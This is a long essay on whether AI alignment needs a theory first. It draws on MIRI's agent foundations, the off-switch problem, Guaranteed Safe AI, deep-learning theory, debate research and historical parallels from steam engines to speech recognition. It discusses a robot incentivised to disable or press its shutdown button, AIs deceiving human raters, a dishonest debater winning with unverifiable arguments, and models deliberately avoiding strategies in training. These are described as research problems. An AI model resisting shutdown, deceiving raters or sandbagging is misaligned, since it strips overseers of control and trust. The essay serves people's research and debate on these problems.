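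Yudkowsky thinks the solution could be simple. He imagined receiving a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, and guessed that people could use it to build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a function that many neural networks apply at each layer. Older networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends a correction back through the layers and multiplies it by this slope at each one, so ten layers of sigmoids can shrink the correction about a millionfold. The ReLU, max(x, 0), has a slope of 1 where x is positive, so multiplying by it there doesn't shrink the correction.

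This example only partly supports his case. Researchers had used mathematics to diagnose the fading correction, but they settled on the ReLU because their networks trained better when they tried it. They could try many functions because the ones that didn't work did little harm.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They rely mainly on the first two premises. They argue that engineers train modern AIs instead of designing them, so the AIs end up with drives that nobody chose, and that any control method developed before an AI can overpower people has to keep working after it can. They compare this to launching a space probe that nobody can reach to repair. They call the current state of the field alchemy and recommend a worldwide halt.

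Many alignment researchers reject the idea that developers get only one critical try. Replies posted under *AGI Ruin* described a common alternative, in which AI becomes dangerous gradually, smaller disasters come first, and developers improve their oversight as they go. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He envisions developers controlling what an AI wants and what it is able to do, well enough to use its work. If they can limit what it is able to do, they may get another try when its motives turn out to be wrong. The irreversibility premise therefore depends on how fast AI improves and how well people can contain it, and a theory of agents does not answer either question.

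### Telling a real solution from a false one

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares gave most weight to the problem of recognising a solution. He imagined a regulator who has to decide which company may build a more powerful system. One company reports that its AI rarely says bad words, another that its AI can't yet deceive anyone, and a third that it has set its AIs to watch each other. Soares doubted that the regulator could tell which of these plans, if any, would work. A mature science would help the regulator judge them, because researchers could find a system's odd failures before running it, or write by hand a program that does what part of a network does, and rival teams could compare their predictions.

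His other two obstacles make the theory-first position harder to act on. Understanding how an AI works would also show people how to make it more capable, and he expected those capability gains to come first. Even a good theory can also fail the first time it is used in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything astronomers saw, with small exceptions such as a drift in Mercury's orbit, but it would give badly wrong results for a spacecraft traveling close to the speed of light. So Soares thinks a theory is necessary but might not be enough. He recommended stopping and looking for some other route to a good future.

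A commenter on the essay disputed its premise that AI used to be a science and no longer is. The commenter wrote that before there were working machines, people judged a theory of intelligence mostly by the standing of whoever proposed it. On this view, AI is more of a science now because researchers have working machines to study.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) that ordinary checks might not be enough. He began with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for their weight and got lumps of steel. An AI trained to do what looks good to people would optimise for looking good far more strongly than the factory optimised for its targets.

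Wentworth's remedy is to find what he calls a True Name, a mathematical definition that still means the right thing under heavy optimisation. His example is a device that must not leak its secrets by radio. Suppose the engineers make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signal inside. Let the inner signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The correlation is exactly zero, but an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that X was 0. Mutual information catches this. It is defined as

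I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where p(x,y) is the probability of seeing x and y together, and p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. Here it comes to about 0.92 bits. It is zero only when the two signals are independent, and in that case no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about X from Y.

A True Name covers only what it describes, so a device with a silent radio can still leak information through its power cable. Wentworth also conceded that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation gave us good nails long before economists described markets mathematically, and the encryption method called the one-time pad looked secure long before anyone proved that it was. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that without the right definition they couldn't tell beforehand which attempts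 would fail.

### The off switch

One concrete problem in agent foundations is how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. In a talk at Google for MIRI, Soares presented a version of the problem with a robot that has a suspend button and is tasked with filling a cauldron. Suppose the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. It has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron if nobody interrupts, and it expects a 20% chance that someone will press the button. Its designers have to decide what score it gets for being suspended.

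| Score for being suspended | Expected score if it leaves the button alone | If it disables the button | If it presses the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the button if suspension scores 0, and will press it at once if suspension scores 1. It has no incentive to do either only if suspension scores exactly 0.95. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed adjusting the score automatically, so that being switched off always gives the robot exactly the score it expected from carrying on.

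Soares, Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein examined that proposal in a 2015 paper and found a further problem. A robot that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it if a wire breaks, or to put a button on a second robot that it builds to help. They wanted a rule that would make an agent leave the button alone, keep it working and build it into any successors, however capable the agent became, but they didn't find one. With such a rule, developers would know what to train for and what to look for in a system they had already trained.

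There has been a little progress on the problem since then. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to control their shutdown button. He suggested dropping one of those conditions, so that agents would have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. In 2024 he and his colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. Theory guided practice here much as MIRI had hoped, although on a tiny scale.

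Other problems in the field are more basic. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant pointed out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that standard theories of rational action treat an agent as standing outside its world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. Someone can also modify its parts, or the parts may work against each other. *Agent Foundations*, an introduction to the field, also lists the problem of logical uncertainty, which is how a mind should reason when it doesn't know everything that follows from its beliefs. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner does know all of it, so the theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 that the trillionth digit of pi is 7, even though someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a one-in-ten chance.

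In *Safety Engineering, Target Selection, and Alignment Theory*, Soares saw gaps in understanding, such as how to handle logical uncertainty, as signs of general confusion. MIRI did not have in mind a particular AI that would crash because of them. As a benchmark, he suggested programming an extremely powerful computer to reliably achieve one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. He thought anyone who could do that would have finished a large share of alignment research.

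These researchers face their own version of the recognition problem. Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is not really mathematics and not really science. A theory of superhuman agents has to be true of real systems, so deriving theorems from axioms is not enough, though it would be in mathematics. But those systems don't exist yet, so researchers can't test the theory against observations the way Newton checked his laws against the planets. Wentworth asks for both a proof and an experiment before anyone accepts a True Name, but the experiments would have to use weaker systems, and theory-first researchers began by doubting that those are a good guide to superhuman ones.

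### Safety proofs relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a related approach that seeks guarantees without a theory of how an AI thinks. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

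Consider an AI that controls an insulin pump. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with a range of values for anything uncertain, such as the patient's sensitivity to the drug. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar on any day must stay below one in a million. The verifier would then have to establish that

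P_w(violation) ≤ 0.000001 for every w in W

where W is the set of all the worlds that the model allows, and P_w is the probability in one of them. If the proof fails, the pump doesn't get the new controller. Finding the proof might take a very capable AI, but a short program that people can inspect is enough to check it, so the AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. Lean already works like this for mathematics.

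The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model and the safety specification. If the model leaves out exercise, a patient who goes for a run may collapse even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want cautious models that represent their own uncertainty. They also rank versions of each part from weaker to stronger, so a developer who can't prove that no harm will occur could accept a bound on its probability instead.

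Physiologists can write most of the model for an insulin pump, but nobody has a comparable model for an AI that advises a government, or can state mathematically what it means not to harm a society. Yudkowsky raised the same objection in his list, arguing that an AI's outputs pass through a world too large and too poorly understood for people to foresee the consequences. The proposal replaces a theory of minds with a theory of whatever the AI acts on, but modeling human affairs may be what Marr called a Type 2 problem, one that has no compact theory.

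### What Yudkowsky and MIRI expected of neural networks

Yudkowsky had earlier argued that people must understand intelligence itself before they can build it. *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators look up sums that experts have typed in, and fail on large numbers. Commentators suggest having a machine learn from text on the Web, waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, or training neural networks to add without anyone understanding how. Yudkowsky wrote that "until you know your idea will work, it won't," and mocked all of these suggestions as ways to avoid finding out what addition is.

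Together, those three suggestions fairly describe a large language model. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a friendly reassessment, argues that the metaphor was mistaken. Learning to add by reading is absurdly roundabout because arithmetic is much simpler than language. But intelligence is broader than language, and a civilisation has written down much of what it knows, so reading may be a good way to acquire intelligence. The metaphor would have worked if intelligence came from one simple principle, as Yudkowsky apparently believed.

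He could point to a real success of theory. When a burglar alarm goes off, a burglary becomes likely, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes it less likely again. AI researchers had invented dozens of special logics to handle such cases. Judea Pearl then explained all the cases together using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Language models can now also answer the burglar question, although nobody built such a diagram into them.

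Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, though he added that this alone proved nothing. His defenders say that he was attacking the argument that a program will be intelligent because it resembles a brain, not forecasting that neural networks would fail. He did not give a date or name a task. But judging from his posts in those years, he does not seem to have thought that a trained network was a likely route to AGI.

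MIRI changed its expectations after AlphaGo. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) concluded that existing techniques had met "surprisingly few obstacles" when scaled up to professional Go, and that rivalling people in other domains would probably take fewer conceptual breakthroughs than its staff had thought. Sutton published a similar lesson two years later. Yudkowsky changed his views more slowly. In 2023 his critic Quintin Pope reported in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that Yudkowsky apparently still doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT would lead to AGI or were reliable enough to matter much to the economy. The doubt about the economy was mistaken. The same year Yudkowsky said in an interview that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected the technology to become, and guessed in a TED talk that superhuman AI was zero to two breakthroughs away, each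 about as big as the transformer.

Ben Garfinkel collected other examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He originally planned to claim that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, but dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

These expectations affected what MIRI worked on. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, and in 2016 added a second programme for AI built by machine learning. In the discussion of *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, that programme was described as preparation for a "relatively pessimistic scenario", in which AGI arrives soon and its technology is not "much more principled" than deep learning. Developers later built the most capable systems with deep learning.

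| Problem | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust a more capable successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Staying safe despite design errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying what people value | 1 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI's best results were in the most abstract area. It made the least progress on tolerating errors and specifying values, the problems closest to building a safe system. From 2017 to 2020 it moved most of its effort to engineering-heavy research, and its leaders later judged that their alignment research had failed. This record counts against a plan that needs the theory before the technology arrives, but, as Marr warned about failed searches, it doesn't prove that a theory is unnecessary or impossible.

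### Capability and alignment

The theorists reply that they always thought powerful AI could arrive without understanding, and that making it safe is a different problem. The first claim is partly true. In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which people have powerful, mature AI techniques that can't be made safe without redoing decades of work. This fear only makes sense if he thought such techniques could become powerful. *Artificial Addition*, however, wrongly treats ways around one's ignorance as things that don't work, and gives no sign that they might work and be dangerous.

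The claim that alignment is different has better support, and it doesn't depend on anyone's record as a forecaster. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that when an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals match its developers' wishes in every case they test but differ elsewhere. Human ratings don't solve this, because an AI can also earn a high rating by deceiving the rater. The successes of scaling on games and text, where the score was hard to fake, are therefore weak evidence about alignment.

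But the reply doesn't restore the general principle that people can't solve a problem they don't understand. Yudkowsky confidently applied that principle to intelligence, and it failed there. Anyone who applies it to alignment needs a further reason, and the missing score is a better reason than the principle. Critics also point out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2025, when he and Soares wrote about trained networks, as he had in 2008, when he imagined a very different technology. This is consistent if the danger comes from any capable system that pursues goals. It also means that language models, which learn from human writing and took a form he hadn't expected, changed his conclusion surprisingly little.

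Scaling solved part of what people once counted as alignment. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had treated specifying human values as a central difficulty, and that GPT-4 could already judge most everyday situations about as well as a person. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a capable AI to know what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Soares made the same distinction, writing that good answers to moral questions mostly show that an AI can predict what people would say. The distinction is sound, since a con artist also knows what his victims value. Still, developers didn't need a theory of human values to build a system that understands an instruction as its author meant it, and such a system is easier to direct than the literal-minded machine in many early thought experiments.

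## The view that practice comes first and theory grows out of it

On a third view of the record, someone usually gets a thing working or measures it carefully before theorists explain it. Yudkowsky's rocket story relies on Newton's laws, which let people calculate an orbit without launching anything. But Newton had Kepler's laws to explain, and Kepler had found those in another astronomer's measurements. People who take this view reject the success claim and accept the explanation claim. Many also accept the guarantee claim but doubt that anyone can write the theory before seeing the systems it has to cover.

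### Steam engines before Carnot

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and outside air pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. The engine turned less than 1% of the heat from its coal into work. John Smeaton later roughly doubled that share by changing one part of a test engine at a time and measuring the result. James Watt saw that the cylinder wasted heat because each stroke cooled it and warmed it again, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. Cornish engineers then raised the steam pressure. They all drew on some science, such as 17th-century work on air pressure, but none of them had a theory of how heat becomes work.

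Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published the beginnings of one in 1824. He asked whether engines could improve without limit and whether some other vapour would work better than steam. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose a rival engine got more work from the same heat. Part of its work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the boiler, and the rest would be free, for ever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whatever vapour it uses. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

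1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Cooling the condenser by ten degrees raises it only to 19%, and a condenser can't get colder than the water that cools it. Heating the boiler to 180°C raises the limit to 31%. Cornish engineers had already found that high-pressure steam, which is hotter, saved coal. Carnot's argument explained why, and showed how much more there was to gain.

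Engineers ignored Carnot's book for years, and physicists didn't turn it into thermodynamics until about 1850. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal by burning fuel in very hot, highly compressed air. He had to give up much of the plan, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its fuel's heat into work, well ahead of the steam engines of the day.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics, as a precedent for neural networks, and adds that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. But nobody could use Carnot's formula to tell whether a boiler was about to explode, and this limit of the precedent matters for alignment.

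### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described how Kepler found his laws of planetary motion, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. Kepler began with a theory that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted exactly into the gaps between the orbits of the six known planets. He tested it against the observations of Tycho Brahe, who had spent decades recording the planets' positions about ten times more precisely than anyone before him. The theory was off by around 10%. After years of work on the data, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses and that a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Ten years later he found a third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun, but he could not explain any of the three.

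Tao pointed out that Kepler had only six data points for his third law and was lucky. Johann Bode later promoted a rule that also fitted the six planets. It puts the planets from Venus outwards at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n times the Earth's distance from the Sun, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a gap at n = 3. Astronomers then discovered three more bodies.

| | Ceres | Uranus | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance by Bode's rule | 2.8 | 19.6 | 38.8 |
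| Actual distance | 2.8 | 19.2 | 30.1 |
| Length of orbit by Kepler's third law, in years | 4.6 | 84 | 165 |
| Actual length of orbit, in years | 4.6 | 84 | 165 |

Bode's rule passed two tests and looked like a law of nature until astronomers found Neptune, which didn't fit it. Newton's theory gives a reason to trust Kepler's third law. In a circular orbit of radius a and period T, the Sun's gravity, GM/a², has to equal the acceleration that keeps the planet on the circle, 4π²a/T². Rearranging gives Kepler's law, T² = (4π²/GM)a³, which holds for anything that orbits the Sun. Nobody has derived Bode's rule in this way. Scaling laws are also curves fitted to data, so it matters whether anyone can derive them.

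Tao also warned against judging a young theory by its predictions alone. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre but kept circular orbits, and his system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the Earth at the centre until Kepler. Theory-first researchers could make the same argument for agent foundations, which has had few practical successes so far. But an elegant young theory can also predict badly because it is wrong, as Kepler's theory of nested solids did.

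### What theory can predict about neural networks

Simon and colleagues concede that the methods for training neural networks still come largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little part in practice. They argue that a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is nevertheless emerging. Researchers know the exact rule by which training changes a network and can record every number inside it, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity. The theory would describe averages over a whole network, much as physicists describe the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

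Its clearest practical success concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The best value normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a very large network takes a lot of compute. Theorists simplified the problem by imagining infinitely wide networks. Their first version, the neural tangent kernel, could be solved exactly, but it described networks whose internal representations hardly change during training. Real networks, whose representations do change, often performed better. Theorists then found that scaling the network's output by 1/width, instead of 1/√width, lets an infinitely wide network learn new representations. Greg Yang and his colleagues built on this to work out how training settings such as the learning rate should change with width. Developers can now tune a small network and use the results to set up a large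 one.

This success partly changed at least one sceptic's mind. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* follows up a critical review of Simon and colleagues' paper. The reviewer had thought of Yang's method as one brilliant person's achievement, but then learned how much it owed to earlier work on how signals travel through random networks. The reviewer concluded that the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed, but still thought that a theory of why trained networks do well on new examples, or of which features they learn, was far from established.

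Another result came from experiment first. Suppose the loss near its minimum is sx²/2, where s measures how sharply it curves. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so once s exceeds 2/η the steps overshoot further and further. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in real networks typically climbs to about 2/η during training and then hovers there, without training diverging. Theorists have since explained that it stops climbing because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, but they can't yet explain why it climbs, except in simplified networks.

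### Deriving a scaling law from the text

Hoffmann and colleagues found the constants in their scaling law by fitting a curve to hundreds of training runs. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived one such constant from properties of the text. This constant, the counterpart of b in the earlier formula, is the exponent that determines how fast the loss falls as the training data grows. Their derivation has three steps.

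1. Words far apart in a text are less closely related than neighbours. The strength of the relation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. The next token becomes easier to predict as the model uses more of the preceding text, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−γ). Putting in the distance from step 2, the avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

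For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. With ten times more data, a model should be able to use 3.7 times as much preceding text, and its avoidable loss should fall by 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141, so the predicted fall was 28%. They then trained language models of two common designs from scratch, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

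The prediction was made only partly in advance, because the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models. There are far too many possible contexts to measure it by counting words. Different model designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach. The team's tests covered relations across a few tens of tokens, while the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

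It is also not settled that scaling laws come from patterns in language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes transformers trained to predict random walks on networks of points. Their losses followed scaling laws even though the data contained no power laws like those in steps 1 and 3.

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. One is predicting these exponents in realistic settings, and another is defining what a "feature" inside a network is. They call their theory learning mechanics and compare it to physics. They compare the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say learning mechanics is furthest from the psychology, which includes most of what alignment researchers want to know.

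### Irving's division of labour

Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate, has proposed a way to use theory in alignment without a full theory of networks. In a talk summarised in *The Sweet Lesson*, he proposed that theorists work out what a training procedure would produce in the limit, with enough computation and data and under stated assumptions, while experimenters check whether those assumptions hold in practice, for example whether training has converged. Work on agent foundations began with ideal agents because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, whereas Irving's theorists can study the training procedures that developers already use.

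Debate shows how the two kinds of work interact. The PSPACE result assumes perfect debaters. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate with people, who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but couldn't fix one. The dishonest debater would make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and then challenge the honest debater to point it out. Once the experiments had exposed this problem, theorists could easily model it, and some have designed new forms of debate to get round it. In June 2026, Irving said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* that there was still no good solution.

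*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies the same approach to a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. It sets out an argument that the system would be safe and the assumptions the argument needs. One assumption is that the debaters don't deliberately avoid successful strategies during training, because training can't reinforce a strategy that a model never tries. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Irving was chief scientist, has based its research agenda on such sketches and invites other researchers to fill the gaps in them.

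The weak point of this view is that experimenters can check the assumptions only on the systems they have. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours. Today's experiments therefore can't show how a long debate between superhuman systems would go. He also recalled a DeepMind chatbot that had learned not to give racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

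### Too late, or never needed

Theory-first researchers can object that a theory developed from practice will come too late. Carnot published his theory of heat engines more than a century after Newcomen built his engine, and Newton explained Kepler's third law 68 years after Kepler announced it. Simon and colleagues hope for answers within ten years, but Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive in two or three. He wants AI development to slow down now. He also hopes to speed up theory with AI, because computers can check the proofs it writes. But only experiments can show whether a proof's assumptions fit real systems.

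One objection is that alignment may never need a theory. Irving recalled that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, argued in about 2018 that if developers train a model on good behaviour and scale it up, the good behaviour will carry over. Irving thinks AI companies do little theory because experiments have served them so well, and he grants that they may be right. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) rejects the possibility that alignment doesn't need a deep understanding of how training data shapes a model. It argues that people did not manage earlier dangerous technologies safely with only shallow, empirical knowledge of them.

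The history of steam supports the companies less than it seems to. Smeaton and Watt could manage without a theory because they could weigh the coal and measure the water pumped for every engine they built, including engines bigger than any before. Developers have no comparable measurement for an AI whose work they can't check.

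## Speech, translation and grammar: were the predictions wrong?

In the 1960s, researchers had no agreed way to judge a program that translated Russian or transcribed speech, as engineers could judge a steam engine by how much coal it burned. Several experts concluded that such programs would fail until somebody understood language much better. They published their reasons, so we can check their claims against what happened.

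### Three predictions from the 1960s

In 1952 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who worked more than half-time on machine translation. Eight years later, in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he claimed to have an "almost full-fledged demonstration" that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator.

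Bar-Hillel's argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* rests on a short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could tell which one the writer meant. Readers can tell because they know how big toy boxes and pens are. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought that enough neighbouring words would determine the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand the text.

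His colleagues asked why a machine couldn't have the same knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

Bar-Hillel wanted translation centres to open soon, without waiting for a theory, and to have people correct the machines' output. In a passing comment on a group at MIT, he qualified his pessimism by saying he did not believe that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn. Bar-Hillel (1962) was just as pessimistic about fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts.

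The second prediction came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the US government. After the government had spent about $20 million in ten years, ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee had good evidence about the systems of its day. People who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. The Air Force corrected its machine output by hand, at a cost of $36 per thousand Russian words, while another government service sold better human translations for $16 per thousand English words.

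ALPAC's forecast was about the near future, and the committee admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden success. It was Victor Yngve of MIT, quoted in the report, who claimed that theory had to come first. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but thought it required "considerable basic knowledge" that nobody yet had. ALPAC advised the government to fund linguistics as a science and not to judge it by its usefulness for translation.

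John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who chaired ALPAC, made the third prediction in a 1969 letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". Two years earlier, Science News had reported on a promising IBM device that recognized the words "one" to "nine". Pierce argued that a machine that could type any English speech was "simply impossible" unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. According to Furui (2015), an article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, one of his reasons was that people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest. On a noisy train, native speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners can't.

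Pierce also accused the field of learning nothing. He said people built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Mark Liberman, in his obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), takes the letter to imply that engineers should stop until scientists had laid the foundations. Bell Laboratories stopped for several years, and many other American researchers left the field or kept to very small problems. The prediction therefore caused some of the slow progress that followed, which can't count as evidence for it.

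### Speech as a guessing problem

Frederick Jelinek joined IBM's new speech group in 1972. He was an expert in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels, and he treated the speaker's words as a message that arrives in distorted form. If A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the program should choose the W that maximises

P(A|W) × P(W)

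The first factor is the probability of hearing that sound if the speaker said those words. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same, so the first factor can't separate them, but the second can if the preceding words are "a bowl of".

The group first thought it needed a grammar to estimate P(W). Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled that a linguist on the team offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. So the group counted sequences of three words, called trigrams, in a large body of text. The probability of a word given the two before it was roughly the number of times all three occurred in sequence, divided by the number of times the first two did.

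Many sensible trigrams never occur in the text, and a probability of zero would prevent the program from ever recognising them. The group therefore mixed the trigram frequency with the frequencies for word pairs and single words:

P(w₃|w₁,w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃|w₁,w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃|w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ add up to 1. Suppose that "bowl of porridge" never occurs, that "porridge" follows "of" once in 10,000 times, and that one word in 100,000 overall is "porridge". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "porridge" after "bowl of" is 0 + 0.00003 + 0.000001, or about three in 100,000. Because this is above zero, the system can now choose "porridge" if the recording is clear enough.

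By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could take dictation in nearly real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, if the speaker paused after each word and had first trained the system on their voice. It drew heavily on information theory, which dates from 1948, but that is a theory of communication in general, not of English.

Jelinek's speech recognition group expected grammar to help, although he liked to joke that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist (National Academy of Engineering, *Memorial Tributes*, 2011). Its members were "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked by hand. They had also hoped that knowing whether the previous words were nouns or verbs would improve predictions, but it didn't.

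Other experts thought the approach hopeless. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the method could not be useful. About five years later, he began to change his mind.

Liberman credits much of the eventual success to a change in how researchers worked. Jelinek's group compared methods on fixed collections of recordings, using a score calculated by computer. From 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA made rival teams do the same on shared tasks. Some researchers complained that it felt like going back to kindergarten. But scoring met Pierce's complaint by making every system an experiment, and it let small improvements accumulate for decades "without any major breakthroughs". Sutton later counted speech recognition among his examples of the bitter lesson, though here the method needed a trusted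 score as well as computation.

### Learning a dictionary from two sentences

In 1987 the IBM group turned to translating French into English, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The formula hardly changed. The program treats a French sentence F as if its writer had been thinking in English, and looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F|E) × P(E).

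IBM Model 1, the simplest of five models that the group published in 1993, estimates P(F|E) from a table of t(f|e), the probability that the English word e produces the French word f. Nobody has to write the table. Take two sentence pairs:

- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

The program starts with no information about which words correspond, so it gives each English word an equal chance, 1/3, of producing each of the three French words. It then repeats two steps.

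1. It divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to the current table. At first all the entries are equal, so "the" and "house" each get half the credit for "la" and half for "maison". The second pair works the same way. Over both pairs, "the" collects ½ + ½ = 1 for "la", ½ for "maison" and ½ for "fleur", or 2 in total.
2. It turns the credit back into probabilities. For "the", these are now 1/2 for "la" and 1/4 each for "maison" and "fleur". "House" has ½ for "la" and ½ for "maison", so each gets a probability of 1/2.

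In the second round, the link between "house" and "maison" has a weight of 1/2 and the link between "the" and "maison" has a weight of 1/4, so "house" gets two-thirds of the credit for "maison". This weakens the link between "the" and "maison" and makes the link between "the" and "la" relatively stronger, which in turn weakens the link between "house" and "la".

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
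|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
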